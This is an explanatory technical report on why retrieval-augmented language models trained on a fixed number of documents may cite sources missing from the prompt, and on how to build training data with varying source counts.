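# Language models that invent missing sources: training on fixed and varying numbers of documents

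## What an invented source is and where the failure was reported

Many language models answer questions with the help of a search system. The system finds a few relevant documents, software pastes them into the model's prompt, and the model writes an answer that cites them. This is called *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. Businesses use it to build chatbots that answer from a company's own policies or product catalogues, and the citations let readers check the answer against the documents.

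An *invented source* is a document that a model cites, quotes or describes although it was not in the prompt. One suspected cause is training on a fixed number of documents. If every training example holds ten documents, a model that later receives three may write as if it had ten and make up the other seven. The only direct account of this so far is a single sentence in *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025), where the French AI company Pleias explains how it trained two small models.

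### From a question to a cited answer

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes a RAG system as a retriever, which finds relevant documents, coupled to a generator, usually a large language model, which writes from them. When a user asks a question, the retriever scores the excerpts in its collection against it and returns the best ones, up to a set number that engineers call the top K. Software then builds a prompt from the question followed by the excerpts, each with a number in front. Each excerpt is a *source*, its number is its *source identifier*, and the number of sources in one prompt is the *source count*. Because the source count can differ between training and use, K will stand for the count in the training examples and k for the count in use.

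*OCC-RAG* (Savkin, Goncharov and colleagues, 2026) includes a good example from its training data. The question asks which unit the main character of a television series belongs to, and identifies the series only as the one featuring Karen Hayes. Source 1 describes Hayes as a character in "24". Source 2 is about a detective in "Law & Order". Source 3 names Jack Bauer as the lead of "24" and places him in the Counter Terrorist Unit. Sources 1 and 3 are *answer-bearing* because the answer depends on them, and source 2 is a *distractor*. The model response goes through the three sources by number, sets source 2 aside, combines the other two and names the unit. If source 3 had been missing, the right response would have been a *refusal*, a statement that the given sources do not settle the question.

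A citation can be a number alone or a number with a quotation. The Pleias models produce the second kind, in a syntax borrowed from Wikipedia's reference tags. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) also ask for a document identifier and a verbatim passage after every claim in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*.

A Pleias model generates the quoted words itself, token by token, like the rest of its answer, so it can attach a fluent quotation to any source number, including one that matches no source. Langlais and colleagues contrast this with the citation feature of the AI company Anthropic, where, by their reconstruction, the model outputs only a pointer and software copies in the passage. If the pointer referred to a source that does not exist, the software would have nothing to copy.

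### Mid-training, and why K is so often a constant

Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining uses a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning comes last and uses a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developer wants. *Mid-training* comes between them. The lay summary of *PRISM*, a study of the technique, calls it "a focused practice phase", and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* defines it as an intermediate phase that mixes specialised data with more general pretraining data. Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that the term has no settled meaning and use it for continued training of a base model on billions of specialised tokens (words or pieces of words).

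The size of the training set determines how often the model meets the same prompt layout. The Pleias training set has 3,126,691 RAG examples and about 9.5 billion tokens, or about 3,000 tokens per example. Savkin and colleagues used approximately 3.25 million question-and-answer pairs. Training their smaller model on these pairs took 17 hours on eight processors, so a modest laboratory could do it. Langlais and colleagues warn that such intense specialisation leaves a model less flexible than a larger model after ordinary fine-tuning, so developers have to anticipate variations and edge cases when they prepare the data.

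Developers can easily forget to vary the number of sources. In *fixed-count training*, every example has the same number of sources, while in *varying-count training* the developer draws the number at random for each example. A developer can fix the count without deciding to, because a search function usually takes the number of results as a setting, and whoever writes the data pipeline enters it once. Pleias's later RAG server, a small program that runs on a Raspberry Pi, retrieves three sources per query by default.

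There are also sensible reasons to limit the number of documents. Prompts have a maximum length, which was 4,096 tokens for the two Pleias models, and every added document requires more computation. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021), an early study of RAG in chatbots, found that considering more documents brought little improvement and settled on 25 to save computation. Benchmarks are another reason. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, two standard tests of questions that require combining facts, supply ten sources per question, and the version of the biomedical test BioASQ that Yeginbergen and colleagues used always supplies five.

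The number of documents varies more in real use. A small archive may contain only three excerpts on a subject, a relevance filter may remove weak results, or a user may upload two files and ask about them.

### A made-up example

Suppose a developer has trained a model on millions of examples with ten sources each, so K = 10. A resident of the fictional town of Eskerby asks when Tarn Bridge reopened. A search finds three excerpts, so k = 3. Source 1 reports that the council closed the bridge in March 2019 after an inspector found cracks in two piers. Source 2 puts the cost of repairs at £2.1 million. Source 3 describes a cycle route that crosses the river there.

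The model replies that the bridge reopened in June 2021. It cites source 7, with the quotation "Tarn Bridge reopened to traffic on 14 June 2021, two years after the council closed it."

Source 7 does not exist. The quotation answers the question, agrees with source 1 and sounds like a local newspaper, so a reader who sees only the answer has little reason to doubt it. The model should have declined to answer, since none of the three excerpts gives a reopening date.

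A model can invent sources without mentioning them in its final answer. Models like Pleias and OCC-RAG write an analysis of their sources before they answer. Such a model could write in its analysis that sources 4 to 10, which were not in the prompt, concern other bridges, and then use source 1 to correctly answer a question about the closure. The seven descriptions would still be inventions, even if they did no harm on that occasion.

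### Errors that resemble it

People use "hallucinated citation" for at least four different things, and the evidence about one is a poor guide to the others.

A model can cite the wrong real source. In the Eskerby case, it might give the repair cost correctly but credit source 3 instead of source 2. This fault is common in ordinary products. *CiteFix* (Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) reports that models often struggled with attribution during the development of a RAG product, and it cites industry studies that put citation accuracy at only about 74% for popular AI search engines. A reader who follows such a citation at least reaches a real document, and the right one is probably next to it in the list of sources.

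A model can also cite a real source for a claim that no source supports. The Pleias paper contains an example, in a sample answer that Langlais and colleagues include to demonstrate the smaller model. The question is about a village on the A5117, a road in Cheshire. The answer gives the village of Helsby a 2011 population of 5,117, a number taken from the road's name, and cites source 8. The same sentence then gives the correct figure, 4,972, and cites source 7. Both sources were in the prompt. The quotation from source 8 is close to the original wording, though not exact, and doesn't support any claim about population.

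Yeginbergen and colleagues noticed that the two open models they tested often produced passages that differed from the source text by a few tokens. A quotation that fails an exact match may therefore be a slightly garbled copy of a real passage, so the mismatch alone does not show that the source was invented.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) distinguish citation correctness (the cited document supports the statement) from citation faithfulness (the model relied on that document when it produced the statement). A citation can be correct but unfaithful if the model answers from memory and then adds a source that happens to agree. Neither applies to an invented source, because there is no document to support the statement or for the model to rely on.

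The most publicized error is citing a nonexistent publication from memory, which can happen without any retrieval. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercial models for scholarly references in four fields and looked them up in three bibliographic databases. Depending on the model, 11.4% to 56.8% of the references had no match that met the study's threshold. When Naser gave the models the same topics without asking for references, 3,030 responses contained no formal citations. *GhostCite* (2026) defines a "ghost citation" as a reference that no major academic database contains, and reports 603 of them in 486 of the 56,381 papers it examined.

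Systems with web search still make a version of this mistake. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the web addresses that ten models and research agents cited. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses did not work and had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. Rao and colleagues did not examine fabricated quotations, which they treat as a separate failure that still needs systematic study.

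These figures have little bearing on the Eskerby error. Naser asked whether a publication exists anywhere in the world, and answering that took several databases. To check whether source 7 exists, a reader needs only the prompt, which contains three documents. One error can also occur without the other. Suppose the model had memorised a genuine newspaper report on the bridge during pretraining and reproduced it word for word as source 7. The report would be real and correctly dated, but source 7 would still be an invented source because nobody supplied it.

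Existing measurements often blur these distinctions. Reviewers for *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025), a test of models on life-cycle assessment, marked non-existent documents in one colour and real but irrelevant ones in another. But the benchmark's score is the number of correct citations divided by the number of all citations, so it doesn't distinguish the two errors. *CiteEval* (2025) is even less useful for measuring invented sources. Before scoring, its software discards any citation number outside 1 to 10, the range of the supplied passages, so a model would receive no direct penalty for citing passage 12.

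A citation number higher than the number of listed sources may not mean that the model invented a source. On Google's developer forum, ivan_b, in *Hallucinated grounding references*, described answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro that cited sources 11 and 13 when the system had returned only eight references. This looks like the Eskerby failure, but ivan_b guessed that Google's search tool gives the model more references than it passes on to the user, and in a different order. If so, source 13 was real but hidden from the user. Nobody in the thread confirmed this explanation, but the case shows why a diagnosis needs the full prompt as well as the answer.

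### What Pleias reported

Pleias is known for training models only on text in the public domain or under open licences. In April 2025 it released two RAG models, which VentureBeat presented at launch as a cheaper option than large language models for businesses, developers and researchers. Pleias-RAG-350M has about 350 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and Pleias-RAG-1B has 1.2 billion, according to its model card. Both are small enough to run without a graphics processor. Pleias built them from base models it had released in December 2024.

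Langlais and colleagues report the failure in section 3.3 of the paper, in a list of "adversarial exercises", complications they deliberately put into the training data. Under source selection, they explain that they capped retrieval at ten sources because prompt length was limited. In early tests, a model mid-trained with a hardcoded source count "essentially lost the ability" to handle shorter source lists properly and might even hallucinate the "missing" sources. They therefore varied the count from one to ten.

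That is the paper's full account of the failure, and it contains two claims of different strength. The loss of ability is stated almost without qualification, though the paper does not specify whether it means wrong answers, ignored sources, broken formatting or something else. The invention of sources, which defines the subject of this report, is the weaker claim. It is qualified with "might even", which could mean that the developers saw it now and then, saw it once, or regarded it as the extreme end of what they were seeing.

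The paper omits the details an outsider would need to judge the effect. It does not give the fixed number of sources, though ten is the natural guess given the cap. It also does not give the number of sources in the failing prompts, so readers cannot tell whether the failures began at nine sources or only at two. It reports no rate of invention, includes no transcript of a failing answer, and does not identify which size of model Langlais and colleagues tested.

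The most important missing evidence is a controlled comparison between two models that differ only in whether the number of sources varied during training. Pleias changed a good deal between its early tests and the release. According to the paper, development took months of iteration, and the early reasoning examples were less carefully made and the model soon stopped learning from them. The developers also removed hallucinated citations from a set of 4,000 model answers that served as the pattern for the rest. Any of these changes could have reduced invented sources. The paper also has no figures on whether the released models invent fewer sources than the early ones did. If they do, varying the number of sources may explain all of the reduction or only part of it.

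The card for the larger model and Pleias's card for the smaller one both show a prompt with two sources about Paris and a correct citation of source 1, but neither mentions the early tests. The short introductory comment on the Hugging Face page for *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources* does not mention them either, nor do co-founder Alexander Doria's remarks to VentureBeat, which concern European customers, languages and the future of search. Langlais and colleagues included prompts with varying numbers of sources in an informal test set to check for hallucination, but published no results for those prompts. Their main benchmarks use ten or twenty sources per question and so could not have exposed a problem that arises with three.

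Outside testing has not settled the matter. Savkin and colleagues, whose OCC-RAG models follow the Pleias format closely, do not report a test of the source-count failure, but they ran the larger Pleias model on their own benchmarks. It fell much further behind the smaller OCC-RAG model on benchmarks with one source than on the one with ten. On HotpotQA, with ten sources, it scored 48.5 against 57.6. With one source, it scored 8.4 against 75.0 on TAT-QA and 37.3 against 79.9 on ConFiQA.

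I would not treat those numbers as evidence that the model is still weak with short source lists, even after training on data that included single-source prompts. TAT-QA consists of questions about financial tables and is scored by a rule that penalizes long answers, while ConFiQA gives the model deliberately false statements to see whether it will follow them. Either benchmark's design could give a small model low scores regardless of the number of sources. Nobody counted invented sources in these tests.

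The remaining evidence is a remark by engineers about a model they had trained and then abandoned. They had no obvious reason to make it up, since it describes their own mistake, and it is specific enough to act on. It is reasonable to believe that they saw a model fail on short source lists. We can't tell from the remark how often such a model invents sources, or whether other models trained on a fixed number of documents would do the same.

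## Why a fixed source count can teach a model to invent sources

No published experiment isolates the cause of the failure that Pleias described. Three explanations are plausible, and more than one could apply to the same model. A model may cite absent sources because its training never penalised that. It may continue the list of sources to the usual length before it starts to answer. Or it may handle an unfamiliar length badly and stretch its output to the length it learned. Researchers have demonstrated the third effect on other tasks, but the first two explanations rest mainly on reasoning about how language models learn.

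Language models learn by predicting the next token. At each position in a training text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The *loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. The model therefore learns to make a distinction only if doing so lowers the loss somewhere in the training data.

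### No penalty for citing without checking

When every training example contains ten sources, source 7 always exists. A model that checks that source 7 is present before citing it has the same loss on every example as a model that cites it without checking, so training does not favour the one that checks.

Now suppose the developer chooses the number of sources at random from one to ten, with each count equally likely. Source j exists when the count is at least j, which happens in (11 − j)/10 of the examples. That is 40% for source 7 and 10% for source 10. A model that gives source 7 some probability regardless of the prompt wastes that probability in the 60% of examples where source 7 doesn't exist.

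To estimate the size of this penalty in an extreme case, suppose exactly one listed source is right and the model can do no better than chance at picking it. If the model spreads its probability evenly over the numbers 1 to 10, the right number gets one tenth and the loss is ln 10, or about 2.30. If it spreads the probability only over the k sources that exist, the loss is ln k, which is about 1.10 for three sources. Averaged over counts from one to ten, using the actual number of sources lowers the loss by about 0.79 per citation. In fixed-count training, it doesn't lower the loss at all, because k is always ten. A real model can usually predict the right source fairly well, so it would gain less than this from checking the count.

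If the same imaginary model is given three sources, seven of the ten numbers it cites match no source, so 70% of its citations are invented. The figure is 10% with nine sources and 90% with one. These are worst-case illustrations, since a working RAG model reads its documents. If it finds the passage it needs and copies the number printed before that passage, it will never cite source 7 from a list of three.

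Fixed-count training doesn't fully explain why a model invents sources. It lets the model cite correctly without checking that a source is present, but it doesn't teach the model to skip that check. Copying the printed number also works with ten sources, and a model could easily learn to do that. Something else must make the model more likely to cite absent sources.

One possible cause is the way developers make RAG examples. Langlais and colleagues generated each question from an excerpt and then ran a search that generally found the same excerpt again, so the answer was nearly always among the sources. They made about 5% of the final training set unanswerable by swapping in an unrelated question. Suppose a model trained on similar data with ten sources per example, and the answer, when present, was equally likely to be in any of them. If the first three sources do not contain the answer,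 the chance that it is in one of the other seven is (0.95 × 0.7) / (0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05), or 93%. Training would therefore favor predicting that the answer is in sources 4 to 10, and the model could still make that prediction in the Eskerby example, where those sources do not exist.

The calculation simplifies by assuming that the excerpt behind the question is equally likely to be in any position. In the Pleias data it was often the first source, so the developers shuffled the order in half of the examples. Still, the calculation suggests that models should invent sources in this way mostly when the given sources don't answer the question.

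*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) offers an analogy from work on AI agents. It examines models that must look up an exact value with a tool that responds but returns nothing usable. The model can either report the failure or assert a value anyway. Changes to the prompt helped when they named an alternative to answering. Removing the instruction to rely on the tool's output did not explain why some changes worked. A model trained almost entirely on answerable questions may similarly have too little practice at anything except answering. But the experiment varied prompts, not training data, so it supports this explanation only loosely.

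*ToolRLA* (2026) deals with calls to nonexistent tools, which is closer to citing a nonexistent source. The share of such calls fell from about 8% after supervised fine-tuning to below 1% after reinforcement learning. The developers also listed the valid tools in every prompt, had software reject unknown names with an error message, and included examples of recovery from a wrong name in about 5% of the fine-tuning data. They reported only the combined effect, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from penalising wrong names.

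### Continuing the list

A different problem arises if the loss covers the whole training example, including the text of the sources. The model then learns to write sources as well as read them, and it learns what usually follows each one, either another source or the section after the list. With K = 10, source 4 always follows source 3, so a model that has to generate text right after source 3 has learned to continue with a fourth source.

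Distractors alone account for 35% to 75% of the tokens in Savkin and colleagues' training data, depending on the subset. If the loss had covered those tokens, much of the training would have taught the model to write irrelevant documents.

An invented source can be hard to spot afterwards. Once the model has written sources 4 to 10, they become part of the text it works from. Its analysis can discuss them, and its answer can quote source 7 word for word. A program that searches the whole transcript for the quotation will find it, and only a comparison with the original prompt will show that nobody supplied the document.

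Varying the number of sources helps less here than one might expect. Let n be the number of sources in a training example. The chance that the list ends after source k, given that it has got that far, is the share of examples with exactly k sources divided by the share with k or more:

P(n = k) / P(n ≥ k)

If every training example has ten sources, the probability that a list ends at source k, given that it has at least k sources, is 0 for every k below 10 and 1 at k = 10. If the counts are drawn evenly from one to ten, the probability is (1/10) divided by (11 − k)/10, which simplifies to 1/(11 − k).

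| Source number | Exists, ten sources always | Exists, one to ten sources | List ends here, ten sources always | List ends here, one to ten sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1/10 |
| 3 | 100% | 80% | 0 | 1/8 |
| 5 | 100% | 60% | 0 | 1/6 |
| 7 | 100% | 40% | 0 | 1/4 |
| 9 | 100% | 20% | 0 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 100% | 10% | 1 | 1 |

After source 3, then, the chance that the list ends is only one in eight in the varying-count data, so a model that has learned this data perfectly will give another source a probability of 7/8. If it samples from these probabilities, it will add an average of 3.5 sources to a list of three, compared with seven after fixed-count training.

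The result is worse at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. Pleias recommends this setting in the instructions for its earlier RAG models. Another source is more probable than an ending after each source up to the eighth, so a model that had to continue from source 3 would carry on to at least source 9.

A different mix of counts would not solve the problem either. For a list to be more likely to end than continue after every source, fewer than one training example in 500 could have ten sources. Even then, a model that sampled its output could continue the list nearly half the time.

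So varying the count does not by itself stop a model from continuing the list. The developer also needs at least one of three measures. Software can put a marker after the last source to show that the list is over, or it can end the prompt by opening the next section, such as the source analysis. Alternatively, the developer can exclude the source text from the loss. The marker and the open section work because no source follows them in the training data. Software has to write the text in both cases, because if the model must produce the end marker itself, the same one-in-eight chance applies as before.

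Research on reasoning models supports the idea that a model learns when to stop from where its training examples stop. *s1* (2025) compared two models that differed in the maximum length of their training examples. A 4,096-token limit cut off 74% of one model's examples, often before the final answer. On the AIME24 mathematics test, that model wrote an average of 20,721 tokens of reasoning per problem, while the model trained on complete examples wrote 6,984 and solved more problems.

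The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes an attempt to teach a model to stop reasoning after 20,000 tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples that stopped at that point mostly made the problem worse, and on one science test the share of overlong answers rose from 18.2% to 49.6%. The developers suspected that the long reasoning chains had taught the model more of the phrases that prolong reasoning, so they tried excluding the chain from the loss and training on the marker that ends it. A list of sources could have the same effect, since each example shows the list ending once and continuing up to nine times.

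### Excluding the sources from the loss

*Loss masking* means setting the loss to zero at chosen positions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual version for fine-tuning, which masks everything except the assistant's response. According to the guide, a model trained without this masking can memorise prompts instead of learning to respond to them.

Masked text stays in the context, where the model can still read it. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, gives each token a value of 1 if the model wrote it and 0 if it came from the database. Only tokens with a value of 1 contribute to the loss, so the model can use the retrieved rows in later steps but is not trained to reproduce them. In RAG, the same masking would let the model learn to read source 3 without teaching it to write source 4.

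*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, warns that without the mask, the model learns to imitate the search engine, as though the retrieved text were its own writing. It adds that masking is easy to get wrong in real code, and recommends building the mask piece by piece along with the training example and testing it automatically.

There is little direct evidence on what masking changes. The closest controlled comparison is in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which introduces a new token during mid-training. One model was trained with a mask, so the loss ignored every position where it would have had to produce that token. The other was trained on the same data with the same settings but no mask. The masked model later behaved markedly more safely under an ordinary assistant prompt, but the researchers could not explain why. They tested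 only safety, so the result shows that masking can matter in mid-training but not whether it would prevent invented sources.

*Tool-Star* (2025) reports a more dramatic effect in reinforcement learning, where the model's reward quickly collapsed to −1 when its developers stopped masking search results and program output. They noted that this contrasted with earlier findings on single-tool training. Reinforcement learning also differs from mid-training on finished examples, so a RAG developer shouldn't expect the same collapse.

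The Pleias paper does not report whether the developers masked the sources. Langlais and colleagues continued training their base models in Nanotron, the same software they had used for pretraining, where the loss normally covers all the text, but this does not rule out a mask. They also attributed much of the early fall in the loss to the model learning its new special tokens. Several of those tokens belong to the model's response, so the loss would have fallen at first with or without a mask.

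The prompts are easier to check, at least for some models. The instructions for the earlier Pleias models end the prompt by opening the source analysis right after the last source, so the model has no opportunity to add another. Pleias's model card for a 360-million-parameter RAG model shows the same ending. In the 2025 models, a language field comes before the source analysis. The paper's examples show this field directly after the last source but do not mark where the prompt ends and the model's text begins. If the model had to open the field itself, and if the training loss covered the sources, it would have been at risk of continuing the list of sources instead.

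Later models avoid the problem more clearly because their prompts close the list of sources before the model starts generating. The prompt for a newer Pleias model ends the user's turn after the sources and opens the assistant's reasoning block, and the code on the model card for occ-ai's *OCC-RAG-1.7B* opens the assistant's turn after the sources. Savkin and colleagues also applied the loss only to the response, so their models have two safeguards against continuing the list, whatever the mix of source counts in the training data.

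### Output that follows the training length

The remaining explanation has the most experiments behind it. In *Sequence Length is a Domain*, Variš and Bojar (2021) trained Transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on simple editing tasks with strings of 11 to 15 zeros and ones. The model trained to copy its input was 100% accurate on new strings of the same length, but its accuracy was zero on strings of 16 to 20 characters and 62.6% on strings of up to ten. Models trained to delete the last character or reverse the string failed almost completely on short inputs too. Copying a short string is no harder than copying a long one, so the models had not learned a general procedure.

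The same thing happened in translation from English to Czech. Variš and Bojar trained separate models on sentences of different lengths and found that each did best near its own training length. A model trained on sentences of 71 to 80 tokens produced translations up to ten times too long when the correct translation had ten tokens or fewer.

Some of the extra text was invented. One English sentence reported that the perpetrators were in custody, according to Marie Štrbáková, a spokeswoman for the Olomouc police. A model trained on sentences about twice as long added that she had become the spokeswoman of the Olomouc army, which the original never mentioned. The model had learned to write long outputs, so it added plausible material when the input was short. This is the closest published parallel to a model that receives three sources and describes ten.

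Newer models show the effect as well. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models to transform short strings of letters step by step. When all the training strings had four letters, the models were 100% accurate on four letters and never fully correct on two, three, five or six. They added or removed letters in their reasoning to match the training length. Their outputs for three and five letters still overlapped considerably with the correct ones.

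Zhao and colleagues also found that joining training texts and cutting them into segments helped, while filling every example with empty padding up to the same maximum length did not. They attribute this to the model seeing a range of lengths when trained on the segments. This indirectly supports varying the number of sources.

A fixed source count may teach a model to invent sources partly because the model learns where to stop by tracking position. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (Newman, Hewitt and colleagues, 2020) compared models trained to predict the end of a sequence with models that were not, and forced both to produce outputs of the right length. The models not trained to predict the end did much better at unfamiliar lengths. In a bracket-closing task, they handled sequences ten times longer than any in training. The models trained to predict the end had organised their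 internal states by position, even where the task did not require it. A model that always sees a list end after the tenth source might likewise learn to count to ten.

These results may not apply to RAG, for two reasons. Variš and Bojar found the effect more clearly for output length than for input length. If the developer masks the sources, the source list is purely input, and the model would have to learn the habit of producing ten sources from the analyses. That could happen if every training analysis discusses ten documents in turn. But in a sample that Langlais and colleagues print, their smaller model discusses two sources and dismisses all the others in one sentence, and an analysis in that form has no fixed number of entries.

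The other reason comes from an additional experiment by Variš and Bojar, who took a translation model trained on all lengths and fine-tuned it on one narrow range. This resembles mid-training more closely than training from scratch does. The model lost much of its ability on longer sentences but kept considerably more of it on shorter ones. Going from ten sources to three makes the input shorter, so a mid-trained model might perform better than the string experiments suggest. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, model the error as depending only on the size of the gap, not its direction. They chose that curve because it fitted their results from models trained from scratch.

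### Why small, specialised models may be more exposed

Langlais and colleagues attributed their models' inflexibility to intensive specialisation. During mid-training, they went through the dataset almost twice, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) about ten times higher than at the end of pretraining. These settings gave the mid-training data a great deal of influence over what the base model had already learned.

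The special tokens may have added to the problem. Pleias took 19 rarely used entries from the model's vocabulary and gave them new meanings, such as the start of a query. According to Langlais and colleagues, the old meanings were essentially gone after a handful of training steps. A base model has seen ordinary numbered lists of every length on the web, but it learns how long a list built from these new markers can be only during mid-training. If every example has ten sources, the model has no evidence that such a list can be shorter. This is an inference from the design, and nobody has compared special markers with plain numbering in this respect.

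Small size alone is a less convincing reason. Zhao and colleagues found similar failures at unfamiliar lengths in models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. In a related experiment on unfamiliar tasks, larger models learned the training material faster but failed in the same way outside it. Fine-tuned versions of two established models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, followed the same trends. A large model trained as narrowly could therefore also learn a fixed source count. Developers are more likely to train a small model this way, because doing so is cheap and the model needs the specialisation to compete.

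### What each explanation predicts

The explanations imply different symptoms and different remedies. The predictions below are for a model trained with ten sources in every example and tested with three, unless the table gives another number for the test.

| | Citing without checking | Continuing the list | Unfamiliar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the invention looks like | A source number from 4 to 10 in the analysis or answer, possibly with words from a real source | Complete made-up documents, starting with source 4, before the analysis | Extra entries or repetition in the analysis, along with other errors |
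| When it happens | Mostly when the given sources lack the answer | Whatever the question | Whatever the question, and more often the further the count is from ten |
| Masking the loss on the sources | No effect | Stops it | Little effect if the analysis also follows a fixed length |
| Opening the next section in the prompt | No effect | Stops it | Little effect |
| Training on one to ten sources | Large reduction | Partial reduction | Large reduction within that range |
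| Testing with 15 sources | The model rarely cites sources 11 to 15 | No invented sources | Errors return, and the model may leave sources out |

A model may continue the list of sources, or it may cite a missing source as if it were in the prompt. The quickest way to tell these errors apart is to read the complete output from the end of the prompt. Whole new documents with their own numbers and text suggest list continuation. If the output goes straight to the analysis and a false source number first appears there, list continuation is not the cause. Quotations also help distinguish the errors, because a model that cites a missing source 7 as if it were in the prompt may attribute a real sentence from source 2 to it, whereas a model that has continued the list can quote the source 7 it has just written.

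The other two explanations are harder to separate because a prompt with fewer sources is usually also shorter. A tester could ask the same question with three long sources and with three short ones. If the failure disappears when the three sources are long enough to match the usual prompt length, the number of tokens was the cause. If it remains, the cause is the number of sources. A tester could also replace the source containing the answer with a distractor in some prompts. A sharp rise in invented citations would then suggest that the model treats the answer as being in a source beyond the end of the list.

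In the Pleias observation, the general loss of ability with fewer sources fits the unfamiliar-length explanation best, since neither of the others predicts broad damage to the answers. The invention of "missing" sources fits all three. Langlais and colleagues responded by varying the count, and they mention no change to the loss or the end of the prompt. If varying the count was enough, either the model had not been continuing the list or some other part of the setup already prevented it from doing so.

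## How to build training data with a varying number of sources

Langlais and colleagues responded to the failure by changing their training data. A developer following their approach writes a question from a known excerpt and searches for up to ten excerpts that match it. The developer then draws a source count, removes excerpts until that many remain, and shuffles and renumbers the rest. A model writes the analysis and the answer only after these steps are done. This order matters more than any single setting, because removing sources after the answer is written will train the model to cite documents that are not there.

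### Questions written backwards

The Pleias pipeline started from documents instead of questions. Its 3,126,691 examples came from Common Corpus, the company's collection of open texts. About 1.2 million used administrative documents, 740,000 used books from cultural heritage collections, 693,000 used scientific texts, and 491,000 used web material such as Wikipedia. Pleias had already cut these texts into excerpts, usually of 512 tokens or fewer, when it prepared its pretraining data.

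For each example, the pipeline picked one excerpt at random, which I will call the *seed excerpt*. A fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 12B model then wrote a query that could be answered from that excerpt. Some queries were ordinary questions, while others were forum-style accounts of a problem or just keywords. Writing queries from excerpts in this way is called *back-translation*, and it means the developer knows from the start which source contains the answer.

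Back-translation tends to produce queries that are too easy. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Teaching Nemotron Greek*, describe a Greek RAG system built at the Athens company Sophea AI. Real users' questions averaged about 176 characters, while those written by a model without special guidance averaged 68 and echoed the wording of the excerpt. Kirouane and Petrocheilos gave the model real questions to imitate and required each excerpt to contain every specific detail its question asked for. An audit found that 97–99% of the questions met this requirement.

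The Pleias pipeline next searched for each query in a random pool of 100,000 excerpts, or 500,000 for Wikipedia. It used BM25, a standard keyword method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Although the limit was ten results, Langlais and colleagues found that too often only the seed excerpt and one or two others were useful. A pipeline can therefore remove many of the sources without harming the answer, provided it keeps the useful ones.

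### Setting the maximum from the token budget

The largest source count depends on how much text fits in the model's context. If C is the context length, R is the number of tokens reserved for everything except the sources, and L is the length of the longest source, the safe maximum is

K = (C − R) / L, rounded down.

Langlais and colleagues had a 4,096-token context and set a hard limit of ten sources. Excerpts could be up to 512 tokens long, so ten full-length excerpts would need 5,120 tokens, more than the whole context. If the developer reserves 1,000 tokens for the question, analysis and answer, the remaining 3,096 can hold six full-length excerpts, or ten of about 310 tokens each. The ten-source limit could work only because many excerpts were shorter than the maximum, or because few examples kept all ten. The average example had about 3,000 tokens, which fits, but we cannot tell from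 the average how many examples were too long.

Passage lengths should be measured with the tokenizer of the model being trained, since the same text can take far more tokens in one language than in another. In the Greek data, the median answer-bearing passage had 1,196 characters but about 1,034 tokens. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that a limit of 512 tokens, a common default in search tools, would truncate about 87% of their retrieval training pairs without warning. With 1,000 tokens reserved, a 4,096-token context would hold just two passages of the median length. They trained their answering model with a context of 8,192 tokens, which leaves room for the six passages in their longest examples.

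A developer also needs a rule for examples that are still too long. Discarding them or replacing their long sources with shorter ones is safer than letting the training software cut them. Cutting from the end removes part of the answer, and cutting from the beginning may leave the answer citing sources that are no longer there.

Lowering the number of sources until an example fits means that long lists contain only short sources, and the model might never train on ten sources of normal length. A table of average source length at each count will reveal this problem, and cutting all documents into shorter excerpts at the start prevents it.

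### Choosing how often each count appears

The Pleias paper is unclear about how many sources each training example had. Langlais and colleagues write that they "randomly dropped a varying number of sources from one to ten". This most likely means that one to ten sources remained, because they state elsewhere that each example had one to ten excerpts. Read literally, it could also mean that they removed one to ten of the ten sources, leaving zero to nine. Their description of the models' workflow gives a third range, one to twenty. That may be the range the models were meant to accept in use, since one of the benchmarks supplies twenty sources, but they don't explain the difference.

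It also does not give the distribution of source counts. If every count from one to ten was equally common, each had about 312,669 examples. The table compares this uniform distribution with three alternatives.

| How the developer draws the count | 1 source | 3 sources | 5 sources | 10 sources | Average count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All counts equally likely | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 5.5 |
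| Half the examples at three, the rest spread evenly | 5% | 55% | 5% | 5% | 4.3 |
| Probability proportional to 1/count | 34% | 11% | 7% | 3% | 3.4 |
| A separate coin toss for each of ten sources | 1% | 12% | 25% | 0.1% | 5.0 |

The uniform distribution is a reasonable default when the developer doesn't know how people will use the model. It is easy to describe and check, and it gives each number of sources plenty of examples in a dataset of this size.

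If the model will serve one known product, the product's search logs can supply the distribution. The second row would suit a system that normally retrieves three sources, as Pleias's small RAG server does. The other half of the examples is spread evenly across source counts because the setting may change. Without that spread, this would be fixed-count training with K = 3, and the model might fail when someone raised the setting to eight.

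The third row favours short lists, which is where Pleias saw the failure. Adding more short examples also adds little text to the training data. Under the uniform distribution, one-source examples make up 10% of the examples but contain less than 2% of the source text. The developer should still keep a fair number of long lists, because finding the answer among many distractors is harder. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested their trained model, the share of correct answers fell from 76.5% with eight passages to 59.3% with forty.

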